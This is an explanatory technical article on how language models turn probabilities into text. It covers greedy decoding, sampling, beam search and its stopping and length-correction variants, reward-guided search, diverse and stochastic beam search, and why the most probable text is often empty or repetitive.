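# Beam search and reward-guided search for steering language model output

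## What does a language model produce, and where does search come in?

Beam search is a method for generating text from a language model. It builds several unfinished texts in parallel, scores each one, drops those with the lowest scores and continues the rest. In its original form, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Reward-guided search follows the same steps but scores each text with an estimate of quality, usually learned from human judgments, either alone or combined with the probability. Both are forms of decoding, the process of turning a model's probabilities into text. Decoding doesn't change the model's parameters, so an operator can steer a fixed model (the base model) without retraining it, though each answer takes more computation.

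### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives its usual size as roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The network takes a prefix, which is the prompt plus any text generated so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model's output at each step is this list of probabilities, and picking a token from it is a separate operation.

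The probability of a complete text follows from the next-token probabilities by the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last of them a special token that marks the end,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

This is an identity and involves no approximation: each factor takes account of everything before it. Programs almost never multiply the factors, though. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability $10^{-500}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, software adds log-probabilities instead:

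$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The same 500-token response then has a score of about −1,151, which a computer handles easily. Taking logarithms does not change the ranking of texts by probability, because a higher probability always has a higher logarithm. A log-probability is never positive, so each added token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

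Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the frequencies in a large body of text, and the training objective doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability means a statement is typical, which doesn't make it correct.

One might still want the single most probable text, which statisticians call the mode. Finding it by scoring every possible text is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 texts of one token, 2.5 billion of two, and $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, of ten, which is barely a sentence. A machine that scored a trillion of these ten-token texts every second would need about $3 \times 10^{27}$ years. Any practical procedure can therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and decoding methods differ in how they choose that fraction.

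### Greedy decoding, sampling and best-of-N

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast and gives the same output each time for the same input. It works well when the model is nearly certain of the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", which a model might continue with "Paris" at a probability of 0.92. But the most probable first token doesn't always begin the most probable text. Suppose that after "She opened the" a model gives "door" a probability of 0.5 and "old" 0.4. Many continuations are plausible after "door", and the most likely has probability 0.3, while after "old" the token "box" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "door" and produces a two-token continuation with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. It misses "old box", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

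Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability given the tokens before it. A program that samples this way produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Aboulalaâ contrasts this with choosing the most probable token at each step, which does not in general produce the most probable complete text. A program therefore needs search to find the text that is best by some score, but not to draw a typical text from the model.

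Few systems sample from the raw distribution, because thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a small probability, and their combined probability is large enough to matter. If these tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a sampler generating 500 tokens would almost certainly draw at least one of them, and would draw 15 on average. Every later token would build on the mistake. Two remedies are common, and they are often combined.

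Temperature rescales the distribution by making each probability $p$ proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats sampling and greedy decoding as solutions of one optimisation problem, which balances the expected model score against a regularisation term. If that term is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, its weight is the temperature.

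Truncated sampling instead removes the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from them. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold $p$, often between 0.9 and 0.95. *IntentCoding* (2026), a paper on code generation, credits top-k to Fan and colleagues in 2018 and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues in 2020. The model's certainty varies from one position to the next, so a fixed $k$ of 50 includes dozens of implausible tokens after "The capital of France is" and may exclude good ones after "The story begins with". The top-p set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when it is spread over many.

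These methods all generate a single text, while best-of-$N$ draws $N$ complete responses independently, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. With $N = 1$ it is ordinary sampling. Increasing $N$ makes a high-scoring response more likely but takes more compute. The chance of drawing at least one response in the top 1% of the base model's output, as judged by the score, is about 15% with 16 draws and about 63% with 100. The draws share no information, and the procedure generates each response to the end even if it goes wrong in the first sentence. Much of the interest in search comes from the hope of avoiding this wasted computation.

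### Candidates and scorers

Every search involves choosing which candidates to generate and which scorer ranks them. A candidate is any partial or complete text that the search compares with others. Published accounts often present both choices under a single name, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a result. Gachot, Allgeuer and colleagues (2026) object to this in *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing*. They break decoding into four steps: estimating probabilities, deciding which candidates to keep, updating the record of progress, and testing whether to stop. In their scheme, beam search and temperature sampling have the same starting point, updating step and stopping rule, and differ only in how they estimate probabilities and decide which candidates to keep. They propose that researchers replace one step at a time with its beam-search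 equivalent to measure what each step contributes.

Speech software from NVIDIA shows that the two choices can be made separately. NVIDIA's *ASR Language Modeling and Customization* describes "neural rescoring", in which a beam search proposes a handful of transcripts and a different language model then scores them. The software usually combines the new scores with the old ones to produce the final ranking.

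| Procedure | Candidates | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | all one-token extensions of one prefix | next-token probability |
| Beam search | one-token extensions of several prefixes | log-probability of the text so far |
| Neural rescoring | complete transcripts from a beam search | a second language model, usually combined with the beam scores |
| Best-of-N | $N$ independent complete responses | often a reward model |
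| Reward-guided search | extensions of several prefixes, by a token or a longer piece | an estimate of reward, sometimes combined with log-probability |

A scorer can only choose among the texts it receives, so even a good scorer is of little use if every candidate is poor. Adding candidates does not fix a scorer that ranks badly, and it may make the results worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a text that the scorer overrates.

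### Reward models and KL divergence

Log-probability comes free with the base model. A score for helpfulness or style has to come from elsewhere, and the usual source is a reward model. People find it hard to give an essay a consistent mark out of ten but fairly easy to say which of two essays they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one, and a neural network $r$ then learns to give each response a number such that differences between the numbers predict the choices:

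$$P(\text{annotator prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that each wins half of the comparisons. The higher-scoring response is predicted to win about 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and about 88% if the gap is 2. Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices annotators made. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt wouldn't change them, and a reward of 3.2 means little by itself.

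Two properties of reward models cause most of the problems with using them for search. A reward model is fitted to a limited set of annotators' judgments, so its scores are least reliable for texts unlike those the annotators saw. It also scores complete responses, while a search has to rank unfinished ones. To rank these, a search can use a value function, which takes a prefix and estimates the reward its completions will earn. Some tasks allow a verifier instead, such as a program that runs generated code against tests, and the verifier's score depends less on anyone's taste.

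Steering by reward moves the output away from what the base model would have written, and it is useful to know how far. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y)$ is the probability of a response under the base model and $q(y)$ its probability under the steered procedure, then

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the steered procedure, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become than it was under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the base model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and steering shifts this to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural-logarithm units). Exchanging the roles of $p$ and $q$ gives 0.51, so the divergence depends on direction, unlike an ordinary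 distance. A procedure that always returns the same response $y$ has a divergence of $-\log p(y)$, which is larger when the base model was less likely to write that response.

### From Harpy to reward-guided search

Beam search comes from speech recognition. In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme to build a machine that would understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors of meaning. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy describes his laboratory's attempts at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first system, Hearsay-I (1972), always pursued the most promising hypothesis next. Dragon (1974) followed every path through a network of permitted sentences in parallel, which guaranteed finding the best one. Dragon reduced average sentence errors from 69% to 51% but ran five to ten times slower.

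Harpy, the subject of a doctoral thesis by Lowerre (1976), *The Harpy speech recognition system*, took a middle course by exploring only a few of the best paths in parallel. At each decision point it pruned everything except what Reddy calls "a beam of near-miss alternatives around the best path". This made it faster but gave up Dragon's guarantee. On a task with 1,011 words, Harpy had a 5% error rate in meaning and ran about ten times faster than the programme had required. Reddy considers the search technique instrumental in this success. However, he was describing his own group's work, and Harpy had other improvements over Dragon, such as merging repeated parts of the network and splitting the sound into segments, so these figures do not isolate the beam's contribution.

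Machine translation also had far too many possible word choices and orderings to enumerate. Statistical systems, which assembled translations from fragments with learned probabilities, pruned their partial translations in a similar way. The neural systems that replaced them in the mid-2010s still used beam search, but ranked prefixes by the network's own log-probabilities.

In open-ended writing, however, beam search tended to produce repetitive text, so developers turned to sampling. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, used top-k sampling, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of GPT-2's success at writing stories to that method. According to Aboulalaâ, by 2026 conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search, and top-p sampling had become the default in the chat products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Aboulalaâ gives no usage figures, but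 the claim is consistent with a finding by Gachot and colleagues, from surveys of the field, that beam search appears in language-model benchmarks mostly as a baseline.

Researchers returned to search with different scorers. The survey by Wang and colleagues traces this return from around 2020, when researchers began using small classifiers to push each token towards a wanted attribute, such as a positive tone. Methods from 2023 reweighted tokens with a reward model, ran a tree search guided by a value function, or applied a randomised beam search to reasoning steps that the model itself had evaluated. In a 2024 method, a verifier checked each deduction before the beam carried it forward. Much of this work kept a recognisable form of the old loop of extending, scoring and pruning.

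Beam search in its original form also remains in use where the input largely determines the output. Gachot and colleagues report that it and its variants are the expected choice in speech recognition, speech translation and grammatical error correction, and the reference method in machine translation. NVIDIA supports it for all the major types of speech model in its toolkit and reports only a 20% difference in speed from greedy decoding. vLLM, a library for running large language models, still includes a beam search module. *Text generation strategies*, Hugging Face's guide to its widely used model library, lists greedy decoding as the default and suggests beam search for summarisation and sampling for creative writing.

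## How does beam search work?

Beam search adds one token to every unfinished text in each round. It starts with a single prefix, the prompt, which has a score of zero. Between rounds it keeps at most $k$ prefixes, where $k$ is the beam width. Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1.

### One round of the search

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of beam search into three steps. First, the model computes next-token probabilities for each kept prefix. The search then extends every prefix by every token in the vocabulary and scores each extension by adding the new token's log-probability to the prefix's score. Finally, it ranks all the extensions together and keeps the best $k$. With a beam width of $k = 5$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the search scores 250,000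 candidates per round and keeps five. Because the extensions are ranked together, it may keep several extensions of one prefix and none of another.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, write the procedure as a recursion. Let $Y_{t-1}$ be the set of prefixes kept after $t-1$ rounds and $V$ the vocabulary, including the end token. The candidates in round $t$ are

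$$C_t = \{\, y \circ v \;:\; y \in Y_{t-1},\ v \in V \,\},$$

where $y \circ v$ means the prefix $y$ followed by the token $v$. The new set $Y_t$ consists of the $k$ candidates with the highest scores, where

$$s(y \circ v) = s(y) + \log P(v \mid x, y).$$

A working program also needs a place for finished texts. The pseudocode below follows the version found in widely used software libraries.

```
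kept = [(prompt, 0)];  finished = []
repeat until the length limit:
    candidates = []
    for each (prefix, score) in kept:
        for each token v with probability p after prefix:
            add (prefix + v, score + log p) to candidates
    kept = []
    go through candidates from best to worst:
        if the text ends with the end token: add it to finished
        else: add it to kept
        if finished holds k texts: return the best of them
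        if kept holds k prefixes: start the next round
return the best finished text, or the best prefix if there is none
```

### An example with width 2

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and every text is two tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, so a search of width 2 keeps A and B. After A, the model gives C a probability of 0.4 and the other two tokens 0.3 each. After B, it gives C 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The second round has six candidates.

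| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −1.02 | kept, ranked first |
| AC | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | −1.61 | kept, ranked second |
| AA | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | −1.90 | dropped |
| AB | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | −1.90 | dropped |
| BA | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | −3.91 | dropped |
| BB | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | −3.91 | dropped |

Greedy decoding picks A and ends with AC, which has a probability of 0.20. Beam search keeps both A and B. A is more probable after the first round, but the most probable sequence after the second is BC, at 0.36. Finding it requires one extra model evaluation, to compute the probabilities of the tokens that could follow B.

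Suppose instead that the first-token probabilities are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for C and 0.25 for B, and that the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A, 0.5 after C and, as before, 0.9 after B. The most probable text still begins with B, at 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. But a search of width 2 drops B in the first round and ends with a text that begins with C, at 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. The search can't return to B, because each round builds its candidates only from the prefixes kept in the round before. The program never computes what would have followed B, so the loss can't be detected from its output. This is a search error, meaning that the search missed a text that scores higher, by its own measure, than the one it returned.

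A width of 3 would have kept B here. With a width of $k$, pruning by log-probability never removes a prefix whose probability exceeds $1/(k+1)$, because $k$ rivals of the same length cannot all be at least as probable. For a width of 5 the threshold is about 17%, and most texts of more than a few tokens fall far below it. Meister and colleagues note that beam search has no formal guarantee of finding the highest-scoring text or even one close to it. It tends to miss texts that begin with an unlikely choice and make up for it later.

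Beam search can even do worse than greedy decoding, as Stahlberg (2019) points out in *Neural Machine Translation*. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.5, or B, with probability 0.45. The best continuation of A has probability 0.4, which gives 0.20, while B has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, which gives 0.225 for each text. A search of width 2 keeps the two B texts and drops everything that begins with A. If the best A text then continues with certainty, while each B text is followed by ten equally likely tokens, greedy decoding ends with a text of probability 0.20 and beam search with one of probability 0.0225.

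### When the search stops

Texts end at different times, and *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of handling this, both called beam search. In the pseudocode above, a finished text leaves the beam and frees its place, and the search stops once it has collected $k$ finished texts. The paper reports this rule in Hugging Face's library and in fairseq, another popular toolkit. In many research papers, a finished text instead stays in the beam, competes with the unfinished ones and may drop out later. Under that rule, the search ends when all $k$ texts in the beam are finished.

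Kasai and colleagues compared the two rules on the same trained models. Leaving finished texts in the beam was slightly better for translation. From English to Polish, it scored 52.7 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, against 52.1 for the library rule. It was clearly worse for summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where it scored 28.0 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with summaries written by people, against 30.3 for the library rule and 30.7 for greedy decoding. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the choice between beam search and greedy decoding, so a report that a system "uses beam search" is incomplete without the rule.

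They also proposed a patience factor $p$, a one-line code change that makes the search stop after $k \times p$ finished texts instead of $k$. Waiting longer ($p = 2$) raised the English–Polish score to 53.0, and stopping sooner ($p = 0.5$) raised the summary score to 31.2.

Stahlberg's pseudocode stops as soon as the top-ranked text in the beam is finished. This is safe with plain log-probabilities, because further tokens can only lower the scores of the unfinished texts, so none of them can overtake the finished one. It is no longer guaranteed to be safe when the score includes a correction for length, as it does in most practical systems.

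### Comparing texts of different lengths

Plain log-probability favours short texts because adding a token never raises the total. For example, a finished translation of 5 tokens with a total of −2.5 beats one of 10 tokens with a total of −3.0, even though the longer one has a higher probability per token. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists three common corrections. In the table, $s$ is the total log-probability and $m$ is the number of tokens.

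| Correction | Formula | 5-token text | 10-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $s$ | −2.50 | −3.00 |
| Length normalisation | $s / m$ | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Google's penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $s \,/\, \left(\frac{5+m}{6}\right)^{\alpha}$ | −2.26 | −2.50 |
| Google's penalty, $\alpha = 0.6$ | same | −1.84 | −1.73 |
| Word reward, $\gamma = 0.2$ | $s + \gamma m$ | −1.50 | −1.00 |

Length normalisation is widely used because it has no setting to tune, according to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018). *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that Google's engineers started with it, then divided the log-probability by the length raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and finally settled on the formula in the table. Setting $\alpha$ to zero switches the correction off, and raising it favours longer texts. In the example, the longer translation scores higher once $\alpha$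 exceeds about 0.45.

The word reward adds a constant to the score for each token. According to *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, it is as easy to compute for unfinished texts as for finished ones, which makes it simple to use during the search. But a fixed reward keeps adding to the score for each additional word, however long the text already is. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* describes a bounded version that stops adding the reward at an expected length, which is the length of the source sentence multiplied by the average number of target words per source word.

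A translation can also have a reasonable length and still skip part of the source. Google's system therefore added a coverage penalty, which uses the model's attention weights. For each output word, these weights divide a total of 1 among the source words and show roughly which of them the model drew on. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that output word $j$ places on source word $i$, the full score is

$$s(y, x) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{\left(\frac{5+|y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}} + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} a_{ij}\Big).$$

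A source word whose weights add up to 1 or more contributes nothing. A word that the translation has barely covered, with a total weight of 0.1, contributes $\beta \log 0.1$, or about −0.46 when $\beta$ is 0.2.

Google tested the two penalties on English-to-French translation with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Plain log-probability scored 30.3. The best score was 31.2 with the length penalty alone and 31.4 with the coverage penalty alone. No combination beat 31.4, so the length penalty added nothing to coverage in this test, although Google used both, at 0.2 each. With both at their maximum of 1.0, the score fell to 27.2. These figures come from the development set, the data used to choose such settings, so the scores for the best settings may be too high. After Google trained the model further with reinforcement learning to raise a translation score directly, the best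 combination improved on plain log-probability by only 0.2 points.

All these corrections change the scorer and leave the search procedure alone. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* argues for seeing them this way because it attributes overly short translations to the model rather than the search.

### What it costs

In each round the model computes next-token probabilities for $k$ prefixes, so a text of $T$ tokens takes about $kT$ evaluations, compared with $T$ for greedy decoding. Ranking the candidates adds comparatively little computation. The total is close to the computation needed to draw $k$ independent samples, a comparison Cooper and colleagues also make. A graphics processor can handle the $k$ prefixes in a round together, so the waiting time grows much less than the amount of computation.

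A beam search has to bring its candidates together after every token, whereas independent samples can run on separate machines without communicating. This helped slow down Google's translation model on graphics processors in 2016. The model took 3,028 seconds to decode its development set on a graphics processor and 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* gives the data transfers that beam search required at every step as one of two reasons for the difference. Google usually kept 8 to 12 prefixes but found that keeping 4 or even 2 lowered BLEU only slightly. It also ignored any token whose log-probability was more than 3 below that of the best token (about 20 times less likely), and dropped finished texts that trailed the best one by the same margin. These two shortcuts made the search 30–40% faster.

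For large language models, memory is the bigger problem. The transformer networks behind these models keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token processed so that the network does not have to recompute them each time it adds a token. *Efficient Beam Search for Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache for a sequence of 8,000 tokens at 2.5 gigabytes in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose parameters take up 15.7 gigabytes. Conventional implementations keep a separate cache for every prefix in the beam, so a beam width of 10 would need 25 gigabytes of cache, more than the model's parameters take up.

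Most of that memory holds duplicates, because all the prefixes share the prompt and usually much of the text after it. Chan and colleagues store the prefixes as a tree that holds each shared stretch once. In their small example, with a width of 3, the tree holds 12 tokens instead of the 21 held in separate caches. The program has to block attention between branches, or tokens from one candidate would influence the probabilities of another. With attention blocked this way, the outputs were nearly identical to those of ordinary beam search.

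*Merge and Branch* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, shares only the cached input, which is the user's history, among candidates. Its language model generates short codes that identify items in a catalogue, and beam search finds the most probable codes. For an input of $T$ tokens, an output of $L$ tokens and a width of $W$, the cache holds $T + WL$ entries per layer of the network instead of $W(T + L)$. With a 2,000-token input, a 100-token output and a width of 10, that is 3,000 entries instead of 21,000. The method does not reduce the computation of attention to the input, which each candidate still does separately.

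### Why the candidates are near-copies

Sharing works well because the candidates in a beam overlap heavily. In the first worked example, BC and AC survived the second round with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.20. Suppose that in the next round the two best tokens after BC have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the best token after AC has 0.6. The new candidates score 0.18 and 0.144 from BC and 0.12 from AC, so the beam keeps the two from BC and drops the one from AC. This happens repeatedly in a long text. Replacing one word of the leading text with a near-synonym lowers its probability only a little, and a substantially different text must outrank all such variants to stay in the beam. Stahlberg reports that the final candidates often differ by only one or two words.

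Similarity among the candidates is a serious problem if a second scorer, such as a reward model, is used to choose among them, because ten versions of one sentence offer hardly any choice. It may not matter to someone who wants a single text.

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, responded by changing the score. Their method divides the beam into groups. In every round the first group runs an ordinary beam search, and each later group subtracts a penalty from candidates that resemble the choices of earlier groups:

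$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{log-probability} - \lambda \times \text{similarity to earlier groups}.$$

The simplest measure of similarity, which also gave the best results, counts how often earlier groups chose the same token at the same position. Suppose "a" has probability 0.5 and "the" 0.4 as the first word of an image caption, and the first group chooses "a". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second group multiplies the probability of "a" by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. This lowers it to 0.30, so "the" now ranks higher. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks, while very large ones led to ungrammatical text.

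Their results are now historical because they come from the recurrent networks of the time. With 20 captions per image on COCO, a standard set of photographs, an index of distinct four-word sequences rose from 5.67 under ordinary beam search to 13.44. The best caption's score on SPICE, which measures agreement with human descriptions, rose only from 27.34 to 28.09. That gain assumes a perfect scorer that always finds the best caption, so a real system would gain less unless its scorer was very good. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) later generalised the idea by choosing the survivors in each round jointly, with a formula that rewards high scores and penalises overlap between them.

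*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) introduced stochastic beam search, which uses randomness instead of a penalty. It draws $k$ different texts from the model by sampling without replacement. This means drawing one text, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one and drawing again. If three texts have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first draw takes the most probable, the other two have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the second draw.

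There is a way to make all $k$ draws at once. For each text $i$ with probability $p_i$, draw a random number $U_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$g_i = \log p_i - \log(-\log U_i).$$

The added noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the text with the largest $g_i$ is an exact sample from the model, and the texts with the $k$ largest values are an exact sample of size $k$ without replacement. Kool and colleagues call this the Gumbel-top-$k$ trick. Applying it directly would require listing every possible text.

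Their algorithm avoids the list by working down from the prompt. It assigns each prefix a value $g$ equal to the largest $g_i$ among all the texts that begin with it. This maximum has a known distribution that depends only on the prefix's own probability, so the program can draw it without looking at the completions. When it extends a prefix, it draws a provisional value $g_c$ for each child $c$, finds the largest of them, $Z$, and adjusts them all:

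$$\tilde g_c = -\log\left(e^{-g} - e^{-Z} + e^{-g_c}\right).$$

The adjustment preserves the ranking of the children and makes the largest child value equal to the parent's $g$. The search then keeps the $k$ prefixes with the highest values. It otherwise proceeds like ordinary beam search and needs about the same number of model evaluations.

Pruning is harmless when the value of a prefix equals the value of its best completion. If $k$ other prefixes rank higher, each of them leads to a text better than any the dropped prefix could have produced. Ordinary beam search doesn't have this guarantee because the log-probability of a prefix is only an upper limit on the log-probability of its completions, which may fall far below it.

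Kool and colleagues tested the method by translating 3,003 sentences from English to French with a 2017 convolutional network. At equal diversity, its translations had higher average and best BLEU scores than those of diverse beam search. These gains depended on a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, samples from the model had an expected BLEU below 10, and sampling without replacement reproduces the model's distribution, including its bad texts. At temperatures below 0.5, the best translation in each set was about as good as the best from ordinary beam search.

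## Why is the most probable text often not the best text?

A wider beam finds more probable texts, but in machine translation, widening it beyond about 5 or 10 often lowers quality, a problem researchers call the beam search curse. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, credit the observation to Koehn and Knowles (2017). (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, decoding means searching for the most probable text.) On 1,000 sentences from an English-to-French test set, Meister and colleagues found that plain beam search scored 36.42 BLEU with a width of 5, 36.30 with 10, 32.83 with 100 and 14.66 with 500.

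The loss in quality from a wider beam is probably due to model error, which means that the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one. Search errors can't explain the loss, because a wider beam generally makes fewer of them. Measuring model error directly requires knowing which text the model ranks highest, and beam search doesn't show that.

### Finding the true mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search, which always finds the mode but is too slow for everyday use. It first runs an ordinary beam search and uses the result's log-probability as a threshold. It then explores the tree of possible translations depth-first, following one branch as far as it can before backing up. Every added token lowers the log-probability, so once a prefix falls below the threshold, none of its completions can be the mode and the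 search abandons that branch. When it finds a complete translation that beats the threshold, it raises the threshold to that translation's log-probability. At each position it tries the end token first, which often raises the threshold early.

This pruning makes a seemingly impossible search feasible. Suppose the beam search result has a probability of 0.00004. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 25,000 of them can be that probable, however large the vocabulary is.

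Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of an English-to-German test set, using a standard Transformer translation model. The length ratio in the table compares the length of the output with that of the human translations.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
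| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that for 51.8% of the sentences they tested, the model's most probable translation was an empty one, which ends before the first word. Beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation, but for most sentences it made a search error, meaning that it failed to find the most probable translation. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left search errors in 53.62% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation models needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

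The mode was also empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger Transformer that the group had prepared for a translation competition. The problem was worst for long source sentences. With the standard Transformer, the mode was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

### Why short texts win

Because the chain rule multiplies token probabilities, an empty text can be more probable than a good one. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.0001 at the start of a translation. The empty translation has no other tokens, so its total probability is also 0.0001. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004, which is less than half that of the empty one. At 0.6 per token, the empty translation is more probable than any translation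 longer than 18 tokens, and about 75,000 times as probable as one of 40 tokens.

A narrow beam happens to avoid returning the empty text. An end token with a probability of 0.0001 is rarely among the five most probable first tokens, so a search of width 5 usually drops the empty text in the first round. A search of width 500 may keep it. If it does, the empty text's score stays fixed while the scores of the other candidates fall with each added token.

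If length is the main problem, exact search should do well when it has to produce a text of the right length. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this on the 48.3% of the test set for which the slower, constrained search was practical. On these sentences, beam search with a width of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU and unconstrained exact search scored 27.2. Exact search also scored 37.0 when it had to match the length of the beam search output, and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human translation. So among translations of a suitable length, the most probable one was about as good as the beam search output or slightly better.

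Excluding only the shortest texts didn't solve the problem. When outputs had to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many still clustered at 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. Length normalisation raised exact search's score to 36.4, recovering 9.2 of the 9.8 points it had lost. Length therefore explains most of the loss in this experiment, though the sentences were probably easier than average because the researchers gave up on any that took more than a day.

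### Repetition in open-ended text

Stories and other open-ended texts have another problem that correcting for length does not fix. Eikema and Aziz cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues that compared generated texts of the same length. Human ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, documented what happens when generated text is highly probable. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the opening paragraphs of web pages, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They compared the perplexity of these passages with that of human text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. A perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.08,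 and one of 1.48 to about 0.68. They also counted the passages that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k sampling, $k = 40$ | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-p sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

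Text from beam search ended in a loop about a hundred times as often as human text did. Wider beams produced fewer loops by this measure, largely because their outputs were shorter. On one prompt, a news story about unicorns, a beam of width 32 kept repeating the name of a university, while beams of width 64 or more ended the text immediately.

The loops arise because GPT-2 raises the probability of a phrase each time the phrase appears. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. After a few repetitions, continuing the loop lowers the text's log-probability by almost nothing, while leaving the loop requires an unlikely token, so a search for probable text stays in the loop.

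A better search algorithm wouldn't fix this, because human text is far less probable than the text beam search already finds. At the average perplexities in the table, a 200-token passage from beam search is about $10^{184}$ times as probable as a human passage of the same length. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because writers avoid stating the obvious, and so keep choosing words that are less predictable and more informative. If so, larger models trained on the same next-token objective would have the same problem. The paper's experiments did not test this conjecture directly.

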